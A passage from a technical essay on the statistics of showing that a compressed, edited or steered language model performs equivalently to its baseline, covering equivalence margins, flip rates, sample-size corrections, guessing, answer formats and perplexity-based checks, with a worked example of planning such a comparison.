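The margin should therefore be based on how much a loss would harm those users. According to *Superiority and non-inferiority*, the margin in a medical trial should be the smallest clinically important difference, which investigators can establish by asking clinicians and patients. According to the article, there is no reason for this difference to depend on whether a trial is designed to detect an improvement or rule out a loss. By that standard, someone who would publish a two-point improvement as progress can't easily call a two-point loss negligible.

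In practice, the margin often comes from what the test can measure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses two points because an accuracy near 95% on 2,000 items has a 95% interval of about one point on each side. It describes this as a limit of measurement and advises anyone for whom errors have serious consequences to use a smaller margin. Two points may be wider than the test requires, because the calculation uses the uncertainty of a single score, while the precision of a paired comparison depends on the flip rate. At a flip rate of 5%, 2,000 items would give 80% power to rule out a loss of about 1.2 points.

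Scharrenberg and Sun chose a margin for ratings instead of right-or-wrong answers. Their scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and they set the margin at 0.1, half a step, as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because the same data can pass or fail depending on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models that differ in how they route text through their internal parts. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the measure of prediction error, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03.

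A researcher who has no margin can still report the smallest margin the data would have supported. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the results exclusion bounds, because they rule out large effects without showing that the remaining effects are negligible. For one comparison, the bound was so wide that the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

According to the paper, its bounds also don't rule out small effects that build up over repeated steps. The same problem arises when a researcher edits a model several times and compares each version only with the one before. Five edits could each lower the score by 1.5 points, which is within a two-point margin, but together they would lower it by 7.5 points. Comparing every version with the original model avoids this.

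### What public comparisons of compressed models show

Singh looked at how often existing tests could support a claim of equivalence. The study found 1,707 usable comparisons in public records that list how a compressed model and its baseline did on each question. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most were community-made compressed versions of models from 2023, which volunteers had submitted to a public leaderboard. The others were newer compressed versions of Llama 3.1 from Red Hat, a software company that also ran the tests.

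| | Community models | Red Hat models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median change in accuracy, up or down | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 68 (4.9%) | 53 (17.2%) |
| Significant difference | 371 (26.5%) | 19 (6.1%) |
| Neither | 967 (69.2%) | 240 (77.7%) |

In both groups, most comparisons could show neither a difference nor equivalence. The last three rows add up to slightly more than the totals because eight comparisons in the first group and three in the second showed both a significant difference and equivalence within two points, as KV-FP8 did above.

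The Red Hat models changed much less under compression, but an even larger share of their comparisons were inconclusive. Fewer comparisons had a difference large enough to detect, and most of the tests were still too short to show equivalence.

Short tests explain much of this. About three-quarters of the comparisons come from MMLU, which the records split into 57 subjects. One of these, high school geography, has only 198 questions. The proportions therefore describe the records Singh found, and a comparison on all of MMLU would be conclusive more often.

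Across both groups, the median flip rate was 12% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. Singh concludes that the change in accuracy hides most of what compression does to a model's answers, because losses and gains cancel out. That is true of the answers, but 2.2 points isn't a reliable estimate of the typical effect on ability, because chance alone would produce a median change of about 1.7 points on a test of 198 questions with a flip rate of 12%.

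In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, but in 128 of these, some answers still changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, 34 of the 198 geography answers changed from right to wrong and 34 others from wrong to right. It would be correct to report "no change in accuracy", but the 90% interval for the true change would run from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about seven.

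### Sixteen claims without a margin

Singh also audited published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. The audit covered research papers, model descriptions and software companies' documentation, and 16 claims met its criteria. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number taken from the test results, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept.

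None of the 16 sources released per-question results for the tasks behind its claim, though three released them for other tasks. Without those results, nobody else can count the flips or run a paired test.

Most of the tests were long enough, however. Singh couldn't check five claims, because they came with too little information or used a measure the method couldn't handle. Of the other 11, ten were tested on more items than Singh's formula requires for a margin of two points. The exception was in the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, which was tested on 1,838 items when the formula required 2,010. Singh had to estimate the flip rates from similar models, and with a slightly lower estimate the GPTQ test would have been long enough too. The audit does not show that any of the claims is false.

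Singh's analysis illustrates why a margin can't come from the results. An earlier version used the largest change each source reported as that source's margin, and found four claims with too few items. Singh later withdrew that reading because a measured change is an outcome, not a standard anyone had set. With a uniform margin of two points, only the GPTQ claim still had too few items.

### Singh's sample sizes, and a correction

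Singh gives the number of items needed on each of eleven benchmarks to show equivalence within two points, with a stated power of 80%. The figures use each benchmark's median flip rate and assume that compression caused no true change. MMLU needs 2,164 items. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs 749 because compression flips far fewer of its answers, but its main set has only 448 questions.

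These numbers come from the non-inferiority formula above, which gives 80% power to show that a model lost less than two points, but only about 60% power to show that its score changed by less than two points in either direction.

At that sample size, the margin is 2.487 standard errors from zero, so the equivalence test passes only if the measured change is within 0.842 standard errors of zero. If there is no true change, the test still fails 40% of the time, because 20% of results are too far above zero and 20% are too far below. Singh explains in the appendix why each of the two tests should use 1.645 for the significance level, but keeps 0.842 for the power, which allows for failure on one side only.

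For 80% power, each side should account for 10% of failures. That means replacing 0.842 with 1.282, and the constant rises from 6.18 to 8.56. Equivalence therefore needs about 1.39 times as many items as Singh gives:

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Non-inferiority at 2 points (Singh's figure) | Equivalence within 2 points (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
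| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 1,037 |
| All 1,707 comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

Singh's figures are still right for showing only that compression did no harm. The correction reverses the paper's remark that detecting a difference takes more items than showing equivalence at the same margin. The constant for detection with a two-sided test is 7.85, which is larger than the uncorrected equivalence constant of 6.18 but smaller than the corrected one of 8.56. The correction also changes the result for GPTQ, whose 1,838 items would be too few to show equivalence even at the lower flip rates Singh considered. The other ten claims would still have enough items.

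These flip rates come from compression, and a weight edit or a steering method may have quite different ones.

### One model or the whole method

Passing a non-inferiority test supports a claim about one modified model. That claim may not hold for other models modified in the same way. Singh compared GPTQ with AWQ, another method that stores weights in 4 bits. Both use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Singh repeated the compression with five samples for each of four models and tested the compressed models on MMLU and GSM8K.

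In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher. On MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the choice of questions.

The usual confidence interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. That is the interval a company needs if it is about to release one particular compressed model. But a researcher who wants to claim that a method of compressing or editing models is safe has to apply the method several times and test each resulting model.

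### Equivalence tests after an intervention

A few papers from 2026 test for equivalence after changing a model. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three reasoning models to write common phrases as single tokens, which shortened their reasoning by 8.1% on average. To check that accuracy hadn't suffered, they tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks, with five answers per question. They averaged the accuracy of the answers to each question, compared these averages question by question and set an equivalence margin of two points.

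Of the 15 comparisons, three showed equivalence, 11 were inconclusive and one showed a loss. Six of the inconclusive comparisons used benchmarks with only 30 problems. In one of them, the 90% interval ran from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 9.0.

The abstract describes accuracy as "equivalent or inconclusive" in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but only three of those showed equivalence and the other 11 were inconclusive. Like "no significant drop", this combined category favors short tests, because a shorter benchmark is more likely to give an inconclusive result.

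The intervals are more informative than the labels. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, one model gained between 0.21 and 1.99 points, so its accuracy rose, but by less than the two-point margin. Another model lost between 1.22 and 5.38 points on the same problems. Zhao and colleagues count this as a failure because the interval excludes zero. The interval shows a loss, but not whether it is larger than two points.

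A non-inferiority test would have passed four comparisons, one more than the equivalence test did. In the additional comparison, the interval ran from a loss of 0.13 points to a gain of 3.13, and the equivalence test was inconclusive only because the model might have improved by more than the equivalence margin.

Zhao and colleagues were less careful in testing instruction following, which the fine-tuning was not supposed to change. One model's score fell from 81.3% before fine-tuning to 79.8% after. They concluded that the ability had not degraded, but they did not set a margin for an acceptable drop or run a statistical test.

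Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a weaker design. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, they tested whether encouraging models to reason at greater length would help them solve puzzles, and measured gains of about one point. An equivalence test with a five-point margin supported their view that the encouragement made little difference. But the test used only three average scores per condition, from repeated runs at temperature zero. Those runs differ only through small computing variations, so the test didn't account for how much the results might change with different puzzles.

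Each model answered 5,000 puzzles under each condition, which would have been plenty for a paired test. But Guo and colleagues couldn't run one because they hadn't linked each puzzle's answers across conditions, and they call the equivalence result "suggestive". Their five-point margin was also loose for its purpose, since it equalled the smallest effect they expected from the rival theory.

A researcher can calculate before collecting data whether an equivalence test has any chance of passing. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) examines whether compressing a model makes steering more damaging to its other abilities, using a preregistered equivalence margin of three points. A power calculation showed that a test of any single combination of model and compression method had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence at a realistic sample size, so the study pooled its results across combinations.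 Pooling increases power, but it supports a claim only about the average, and one combination could still be worse.

A model can also pass an equivalence test because the questions can't reveal a difference. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) uses steering to study when models wrongly give in to other models' opinions, and tests whether steering affects harmful and helpful changes of mind equally. In one setting, steering raised accuracy to 100% in both conditions, which left no room for a difference, so the paper does not interpret the equivalence test there. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* guards against the same problem by including a model with a different kind of routing. The measurements clearly separated that model from the others, so they could detect a difference of that size.

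## Which losses can a short suite catch, and which does it miss at any length?

A ten-question suite will usually reveal that an intervention has wrecked a model. It will usually miss a loss of 10 or 20 percentage points, and it will almost never show a loss of two or three. Adding questions can make these smaller losses detectable, but some losses stay hidden however long the suite is, because the questions are too easy, cover the wrong subjects or hardly involve what the intervention changed.

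### Collapse

A single edit can leave a language model unusable. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes a test of ROME, a method that finds where a model stores a fact and rewrites the weights there. After researchers used ROME to insert into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model produced meaningless text, and its scores on three standard tasks fell almost to the level of random guessing.

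They then applied ROME to CounterFact, a collection of false statements for testing editing methods, starting from the original model for each edit. They counted a collapse whenever the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose above 1,000. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 7B, a small share of all the edits they tried.

Other methods damaged models gradually over many edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, edited several models one fact at a time and tested their general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. With most methods, Llama 2 7B kept its abilities for up to about 20 edits, but KN did severe damage in fewer than ten, and PMET did little harm even after hundreds. After 10,000 edits, the models answered every question with an empty string or random characters.

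Newer editing methods preserve a model's general abilities through many more edits. AlphaEdit, for example, limits each change to directions in the weights that a sample of the model's other knowledge doesn't use. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed that these abilities mostly held up for 3,000 edits, the most tested originally, but found that they deteriorated from about 5,000 edits. By 10,000, Llama 3 8B's F1 score on MMLU had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always picked the same option out of four would also score about 0.1 if the score is averaged over the options, so little of the ability may have remained.

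GPT-J held up better, though some of its results are hard to interpret. The share of its edits that worked fell from nearly 100% after 2,000 edits to 48% after 5,000, then rose to 98% after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether that recovery was real.

Steering can cause a collapse too. In *Steering Under Compression*, researchers steered four models to reason more briefly. They shortened the reasoning by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model. With stronger steering, the models stopped at once and returned nothing, a failure that any ten questions would reveal.

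### Smaller losses

After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B still did about as well as before on general benchmarks, but it had become worse at facts closely related to the edited ones. CounterFact includes questions about such neighbouring facts, which an edit should leave alone. Suresh and Hariharan's scores on them show losses of very different sizes:

| Model | Before editing | After 2,000 edits | Drop (points) |
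|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.5% | 69.0% | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 66.1% | 12.0 |
| GPT-J | 83.4% | 75.7% | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | 80.0% | 4.0 |

Even if all ten questions in a suite were of this kind, the exact paired test would detect a loss as large as Llama 3 8B's only about 3% of the time.

Steering can cause losses of similar size in abilities that nobody was monitoring. Raj chose steering strengths that kept MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks within three points of the baseline, then tested the steered models on GSM8K, which had played no part in the choice. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction. The confidence interval supported a decrease in only 14 of the 56, because Raj used 64 questions. If steering flips 30% of the answers, a 95% interval from 64 questions can reliably detect only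 losses of about 19 points or more. The average is better evidence than any single result, although all 56 combinations used the same questions.

*Steering Under Compression* reports smaller losses. Steering the tone of three uncompressed models, usually far enough to get half of the largest possible effect, lowered GSM8K accuracy by two to five points. Detecting losses that small takes hundreds of questions or more. If an intervention only turns right answers wrong, the score on a ten-question suite will stay the same 60% of the time when the true loss is five points, and 82% of the time when it is two.

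### The case for short suites as alarms

There is still a good argument for asking ten questions after every edit. ROME worked normally on most facts but ruined the model on a few, so a researcher couldn't tell from its average record which edits were dangerous. Running full benchmarks after each edit would take far too long, as *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* points out, but ten questions take only seconds.

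A drop in score also doesn't have to be statistically significant to raise an alarm, because a false alarm only leads to a longer test. Suppose the researcher investigates whenever the score falls by three or more. If harmless edits flip 10% of answers, half in each direction, 0.8% of those edits will set off the alarm. At a flip rate of 20%, 3.6% will.

If an edit only turns right answers wrong, this rule will catch 7% of 10-point losses, 32% of 20-point losses, 62% of 30-point losses and 95% of 50-point losses. The exact paired test catches only 15% of 30-point losses. The rule catches more because it relies on the researcher knowing roughly how many answers a harmless edit flips. The exact test has less power because it limits false alarms at any flip rate.

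A short suite also lets the researcher read every answer, which can reveal damage that the scores miss. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that standard measures of editing typically check only the first token of an answer. In one example, an edit taught a model that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The model then falsely wrote that his teammate Stephen Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, but the standard measure of side effects still gave the edit a perfect score.

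Gu and colleagues also had people rate answers to 20 questions and to related questions that the edits shouldn't have affected. Ratings ran from 0 to 5, where 5 meant essentially correct. AlphaEdit scored 96.6% on the standard measure of edit success and 96.2% on the standard measure of leaving other answers unchanged, but the average rating on one group of related questions fell from 3.60 to 2.90. Average ratings fell for all three editing methods and all three groups of questions. The comparison between methods is weak because their average ratings differed by up to 1.2 points even before editing, which is more than any of the drops.

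Suresh and Hariharan had a similar experience with AlphaEdit. About 99% of the edits to the three original models worked by the usual measure, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. A fault in the text-generation code explained some of this. Replacing that code improved the unedited models' scores, but the edited models' text was still incoherent, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the editing or another fault caused this. Either way, reading a few answers would have revealed the problem.

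### Questions that barely touch the intervention

The original plan in *Steering Under Compression* was to use MMLU as the main check for damage, but the MMLU score stayed flat at every steering strength, including strengths that clearly changed the models' behaviour.

This happened because the researchers added the steering signal only at the last token position. When a model writes out a solution to a math problem, each new token becomes the last one, so the steering acts hundreds of times and its effects can build up. A multiple-choice answer on MMLU comes from a single pass through the model, so the steering acts only once. When the researchers steered every position in a control run, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36.

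The control shows that MMLU scores can respond to steering when there is enough of it. It doesn't show that the original steering had done hidden damage to the models' general knowledge, because steering every position is a much stronger intervention. Under the original method, a flat MMLU score is weak evidence of what happens in long answers, and adding more multiple-choice questions wouldn't change that. The researchers found the losses of two to five points when they switched to GSM8K, where models write out their working.

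A hand-written suite can have the same problem. If a steering method acts during generation and all ten questions have one-word answers, the suite tests the model with almost no steering applied. At least some questions should require answers as long as the ones people will ask the model to write.

### Questions that are too easy

The loss of the capital city in the running example is unusual. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding random noise to the weights, removing layers, pruning and quantization. They increased the damage in steps and tested 16 kinds of short question at each step. The capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost.

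Wang and Bagci explain this with the answer margin, the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. Damage shifts the two probabilities, but the answer stays right until the shift exceeds the margin. A question about a famous capital might have such a large margin that the model would still answer it correctly after losing much of the knowledge it holds with smaller margins.

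One formula gives the share of a task's score that survives damage, after correcting for guessing, as exp(−n × h), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task. In an exploratory analysis, n was roughly proportional to 1/margin², so halving the margin made a task about four times as fragile. If damage leaves 95% of the score on one task, a task with half the margin would keep about 0.95⁴, or 81%. The exponent of 2 is a typical value, but it ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 across models.

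A perfect baseline score may therefore mean the questions are too easy, but a lower score doesn't guarantee that they are hard enough. In six of seven models, the margin predicted which tasks would fail first better than baseline accuracy did. Within a subject, rarer facts were more fragile. Models lost capitals sooner if the city and country seldom appeared together in a large public collection of text, even though the undamaged models had answered all of them correctly.

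Adding more questions about famous capitals would make a suite longer without making it much more sensitive. Less familiar facts and longer calculations would be better choices. In Wang and Bagci's tests, each extra number in an addition problem made it more fragile.

This evidence comes from compression and random damage. A weight edit can directly target a fact the model recalls very reliably, and other facts may then fail in a different order. Even for compression, the order of losses with GPTQ differed between models, and tasks with long answers didn't have a consistent place in that order.

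Questions can also be too hard to reveal a loss. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL scored poorly before Suresh and Hariharan edited them, and their scores changed little over 10,000 edits. Llama 3 8B started much higher and fell to about their level. The edits may not have harmed the two weaker models, or those models may have had no ability at this task to lose.

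### Guessing

A model that has lost all its knowledge will still get about half of a set of two-option questions right. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing correctly. Its expected accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × g.

If the share of questions the model knows (k) falls by 20 points, accuracy falls by 20 × (1 − g) points, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. The drop in accuracy is 20 points on a test with written answers that can't be guessed, 15 with four options and 10 with two. At the same flip rate, a two-option test therefore needs four times as many questions as a written-answer test to detect the same loss.

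Guessing can even hide a collapse from a ten-item suite. The table shows what happens if a model with a true accuracy of 90% loses everything and starts to guess:

| Type of question | Accuracy after collapse | Power of the exact paired test | Chance that the score falls by three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Four options | 25% | 82% | 99% |
| Two options | 50% | 35% | 79% |

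*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* includes an example in which a collapsed model scored only 16 points lower than one that had not collapsed. After one ROME edit, GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 6,275 and it scored 54.6% on PIQA, which asks the model to choose between two solutions to an everyday problem. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing. After a different edit, which did not cause a collapse, it scored 70.8%.

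The usual correction is to measure how much of the score above chance the model kept:

(score after − chance) / (score before − chance).

If 70.8% is the comparison, the collapsed model kept (54.6 − 50)/(70.8 − 50), or about 22%, of the above-chance accuracy. Correcting for chance makes tasks with different numbers of options comparable, but it adds no information, so a short two-option test is just as noisy afterwards.

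Wang and Bagci examined 20 published studies of how models lose abilities and found that chance and answer format had distorted many of the studies' conclusions. At least 12 headline conclusions weakened, vanished or reversed when Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared like with like. Thirteen of the studies ranked tasks by how easily they were damaged and gave enough figures to recalculate the ranking. Nine of those rankings weakened, vanished or reversed.

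Correcting for guessing can reverse which ability appears to have suffered more. *Context length alone hurts LLM performance despite perfect retrieval* (2025) tested models with longer prompts, and Mistral 7B lost 34.2 points on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, and 20.3 on MMLU. But a model can get 25% on MMLU by guessing and almost nothing on GSM8K. After the correction, Mistral had lost 48% of its GSM8K score and 70% of its MMLU score. In another of the studies, a heavily compressed model's MMLU score rose from 3.7% to 26.1% when the prompt included worked examples, but this large gain only brought it to the level of guessing.

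Wang and Bagci read some of the numbers from graphs, so those figures may be off by a point or two. The 20 studies cover compression, further training, hardware faults and longer prompts, among other things, but not weight edits or activation steering. But chance affects scores the same way whatever caused the damage, so the lesson very likely applies to them too.

Damage can raise a score if the unmodified model scored below chance. Li and colleagues found that many editing methods improved results on tests of truthfulness and toxicity after 100 edits. They suspect that the edits disrupted the models so badly that the improvement was meaningless.

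### The form of the answer

Wang and Bagci asked each question in four ways. The model had to choose between possible answers, write the answer alone, write it in JSON, or write it twice with a comma in between. As damage increased, writing the answer alone was typically 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it, writing it in JSON was 2.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice was eight times as fragile.

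Some of this is a real difference in ability. A damaged model may still pick out a correct answer from a list when it can no longer produce that answer itself. Multiple-choice questions therefore tend to understate damage for anyone who needs the model to write answers.

Strict answer formats can make a loss of ability look larger than it is. When Wang and Bagci tested whether damaged models could call software functions, 68.4% of the errors caused by the damage were format failures, and 77.4% of those failures still had the right function and inputs. Wang and Bagci recommend comparing abilities within one answer format, correcting for chance, and reporting format failures separately from wrong answers.

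Errors in the grading program have similar effects. *Steering Under Compression* reports that changing the program's rule for finding the final answer to each GSM8K problem changed the grades of 1,644 stored answers. Under the old rule, one run on Llama had seemed too badly damaged to include in the analysis.

### Subjects that nobody asked about

Suppose an edit damages five subjects out of 100, and the researcher picks ten subjects at random to test. The chance of missing all five is about 58%. Asking 100 questions per subject instead of one measures those ten subjects much more precisely, but the chance of missing all five damaged subjects is still about 58%.

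Researchers disagree about how evenly edits damage a model's abilities. Li and colleagues found that editing affected general knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning to roughly the same extent. If that is generally true, questions on almost any subject could detect the loss. Suresh and Hariharan found much less even losses in Llama 3 8B, whose scores fell most on tests that depend on factual knowledge and reading. The losses also depended on which set of facts was edited. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, the model had lost 20.5 points on neighbouring facts, but after 2,000 edits from another collection, ZsRE, its score on the questions meant to detect side effects had not fallen.

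The benchmarks Raj used to choose the steering strengths had more than 1,400 questions each, enough to detect fairly small losses. But their coverage was too narrow to reveal the ten-point average loss in school mathematics, because none of them required the model to work through such problems.

Model-editing researchers usually measure side effects by locality, which is whether a model's answers to some unrelated questions stay the same. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LadderEdit*, a method for storing large numbers of edits, that a perfect score means only that the model had no failures on a finite set of questions. The collapsed GPT-2 XL with a perplexity of 6,275 had a perfect locality score, while the edited model that still worked scored zero.

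People who write their own questions can also miss damage because they know what the edit is supposed to leave alone. A researcher who has just changed the name of a company's chief executive in a model will naturally think of testing unrelated subjects such as arithmetic, translation and capital cities, which are probably the least likely to be damaged. Damage is more likely in answers about the company's founder, the previous chief executive or the head of a rival firm, which use similar knowledge. The researcher might leave these questions out because it isn't obvious how the edit should affect them. This is an argument about how people write tests, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect.

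If a researcher adjusts an edit until it passes a suite, the final score partly reflects luck with those questions. All of Raj's steering settings met the one-point limit on the questions used to choose them, but most failed on new ones. Luck with the original questions may partly explain the failures, though some settings may have failed only because Raj required the whole confidence interval to stay within the limit. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by using one set of questions to decide how to store an edit and a separate set to report the results.

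### Perplexity and divergence

Some measurements don't need questions at all. To calculate perplexity, the researcher gives the model a passage of ordinary text and records the probability p that it assigns to each actual next token. For N tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-tenth would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

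A short passage contains hundreds of tokens, and the probability a model gives each one shows small changes that a right-or-wrong grade would hide. Raj used 32,768 tokens for each model and found that steering raised perplexity by 6.63% on average, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 6%. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* found that 50 sentences were enough to identify the edits that had caused a collapse.

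Perplexity is good for detecting severe damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* shows that task scores tend to fall as perplexity rises, but it tested this mostly at extreme values, from about 100 to 50,000. Its results don't show that a rise of a few percent can be used to estimate how much ability a model has lost.

A second measure compares the two models directly. At each position in a text, the baseline gives every possible next token x a probability p(x), and the modified model gives it q(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of

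p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

over all tokens. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. Averaged over a long text, it can detect changes too small to flip a single answer.

Wang and Bagci tested whether perplexity and KL divergence could predict how much ability a damaged model had lost. They worked out the relationship on seven models and used it to predict the losses in an eighth, then repeated this for each model in turn. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Perplexity scored −0.880 and KL divergence −0.153, so both were worse than guessing the average. The same rise in perplexity went with different losses in different models. A researcher working with only one model might still find a useful relationship, but would have to establish it with graded questions first.

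Neither measure can replace those questions, because both depend on how often something appears in the text. Suppose an edit makes a model forget one fact, and the probability of the correct token falls from 90% to 0.1%. If that token appears once in Raj's 32,768 tokens, perplexity rises by 0.02%, which is far too small to notice.

Perplexity and KL divergence can also rise when the model hasn't lost any ability. Steering a model to write more cheerfully makes neutral text less probable, which raises both measures even if the model can do arithmetic as well as before. Like the flip rate, KL divergence measures how much the model changed, so it doesn't distinguish improvements from losses.

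Gu and colleagues propose another sensitive measure. They ask the model the same question in several wordings, collect several answers to each, and measure how much the answers vary. Single edits increased this variation by 12% to 87% across every combination of method, model and dataset they tested. But it also increased with IKE, a method that puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Some of the increase may therefore come from the conflict between the new fact and what the model learned in training, rather than from damage to the weights.

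## What would an adequate comparison of a modified model with its baseline require?

Suppose the researcher wants to release the edited model and state that correcting the chief executive's name reduced its accuracy by less than three percentage points. To support that claim, the researcher needs roughly 800 to 1,500 questions, a short pilot and two control runs, and has to make several decisions before seeing any results.

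### The question and the margin

The researcher first lists the abilities that the edit might harm. Related facts about the company and its rivals are most at risk. The researcher also wants to check less familiar general knowledge, arithmetic with written working, translation and coding. The test has the same number of questions in each of these five areas, and its results will apply only to them.

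To support the planned statement, the researcher needs a non-inferiority test, which tests whether any loss is smaller than a set margin, rather than a test of whether there was any loss at all. The margin here is three points on average accuracy across the five areas.

A margin on the average can hide a large loss in one area. If arithmetic fell by almost 15 points and the other four areas did not change, the average would fall by less than three points. The researcher therefore also plans to test each area separately for a loss.

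These choices go into a dated document, along with the grading rule, the temperature and the statistical tests. The number of questions can't be set until after the pilot.

### Estimating the flip rate

For the pilot, the researcher writes 200 questions, runs the baseline on them twice and runs the edited model once. Suppose the edited model's results differ from the baseline's first run on 24 questions, a flip rate of 12%. That happens to be the median flip rate Singh found for compressed models. The planning formula then gives

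n ≈ 6.18 × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 825 independent questions.

A pilot of 200 questions gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate. If 24 of the 200 answers flip, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 8% to 17%, so the full comparison would need between 560 and 1,180 questions. For a cautious plan, Singh recommends the 75th percentile of flip rates in similar comparisons. Across all of Singh's comparisons, that was 22.5%, which would require about 1,550 questions.

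The figure of 825 also assumes that the edit did no harm, in which case the test would pass 80% of the time. If the edit lowered the score by half a point, the test would pass about 67% of the time, and if it lowered the score by one point, about 50%.

The baseline's second run is a rerun control, which helps the researcher decide whether to ask each question more than once. If the two baseline runs differ on only four of the 200 questions, randomness explains few of the 24 flips, and repeating each question would remove little noise. If they differ on 20, averaging several answers per question would reduce the number of questions needed.

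The main test should exclude the pilot questions, because the researcher has already read the answers to them and may have reworded some questions or adjusted the grading rule to suit those answers.

### When questions come in groups

Few people can write 825 unrelated questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that benchmark writers usually generate their prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. The researcher might similarly write five questions about each company or five versions of each arithmetic problem.

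The design effect shows how much this costs. It is the variance of a result from grouped questions divided by the variance from the same number of independent questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For groups of g questions with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, it is

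1 + (g − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The researcher needs 825 × 1.8 = 1,485 questions, or 297 groups. The table shows the number of questions for other groupings:

| Questions per group | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 825 | 825 |
| 2 | 908 | 990 | 1,238 |
| 5 | 1,155 | 1,485 | 2,475 |
| 10 | 1,568 | 2,310 | 4,538 |

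A suite with more questions per topic needs more questions in total but fewer topics. At a correlation of 0.2, using ten questions per topic requires 231 topics, which may suit someone who finds it harder to think of new topics than new questions.

The correlation has to be calculated from the paired differences, which are the changes in score on each question. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it as the share of the variance in these differences that lies between groups. A correlation calculated from one model's scores can be much higher, because all the questions in a group may be hard. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's largely removes the effect of difficulty, since both models answer the same questions. *Who Gets Named* (2026) warns that when different models answer the same prompts, the ordinary design effect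 corrects in the wrong direction.

A single model's scores on related questions can be very highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation between scores on questions from the same rule is close to 0.9. Its several thousand questions therefore measure one model's accuracy only about as precisely as 130 independent questions would.

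In the running example, the researcher rounds up to 1,500 questions, with 60 groups in each of the five areas. The analysis also has to account for the grouping. If it treated all 1,500 questions as independent, an edit with a true loss of exactly three points would pass 11% of the time instead of 5%.

### Two controls

In the main test, the baseline again answers every question twice. If 2% of its results flip between runs, its two scores should be within about one point of each other 95% of the time. A larger gap suggests that something other than the edit, such as a change of server or software, affects the scores. The researcher has to find the cause before comparing the models.

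The rerun control can't show whether the questions are sensitive to damage. A suite of very easy questions would give the same score on both runs and still miss a real loss. The researcher therefore also needs to run the suite on a deliberately damaged model and confirm that it detects the damage.

Before testing the edited model, the researcher should check the questions on a model with a known, modest loss, perhaps six points, measured on a separate large benchmark. A severely damaged model would not be a useful check because almost any ten questions would reveal the damage. With a six-point loss and a 15% flip rate, the planned 1,500 questions would show a significant loss more than 99% of the time. If they didn't, the questions would most likely be too easy or cover the wrong subjects, and the researcher would have to replace them.

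The damage should also resemble what the real intervention might cause, because questions that detect a strong intervention can miss a weaker one, as MMLU did in *Steering Under Compression*. For a weight edit, a good control is to apply the same editing method to about 2,000 unrelated facts, which was enough to cause moderate harm in Suresh and Hariharan's tests.

### A worked precedent

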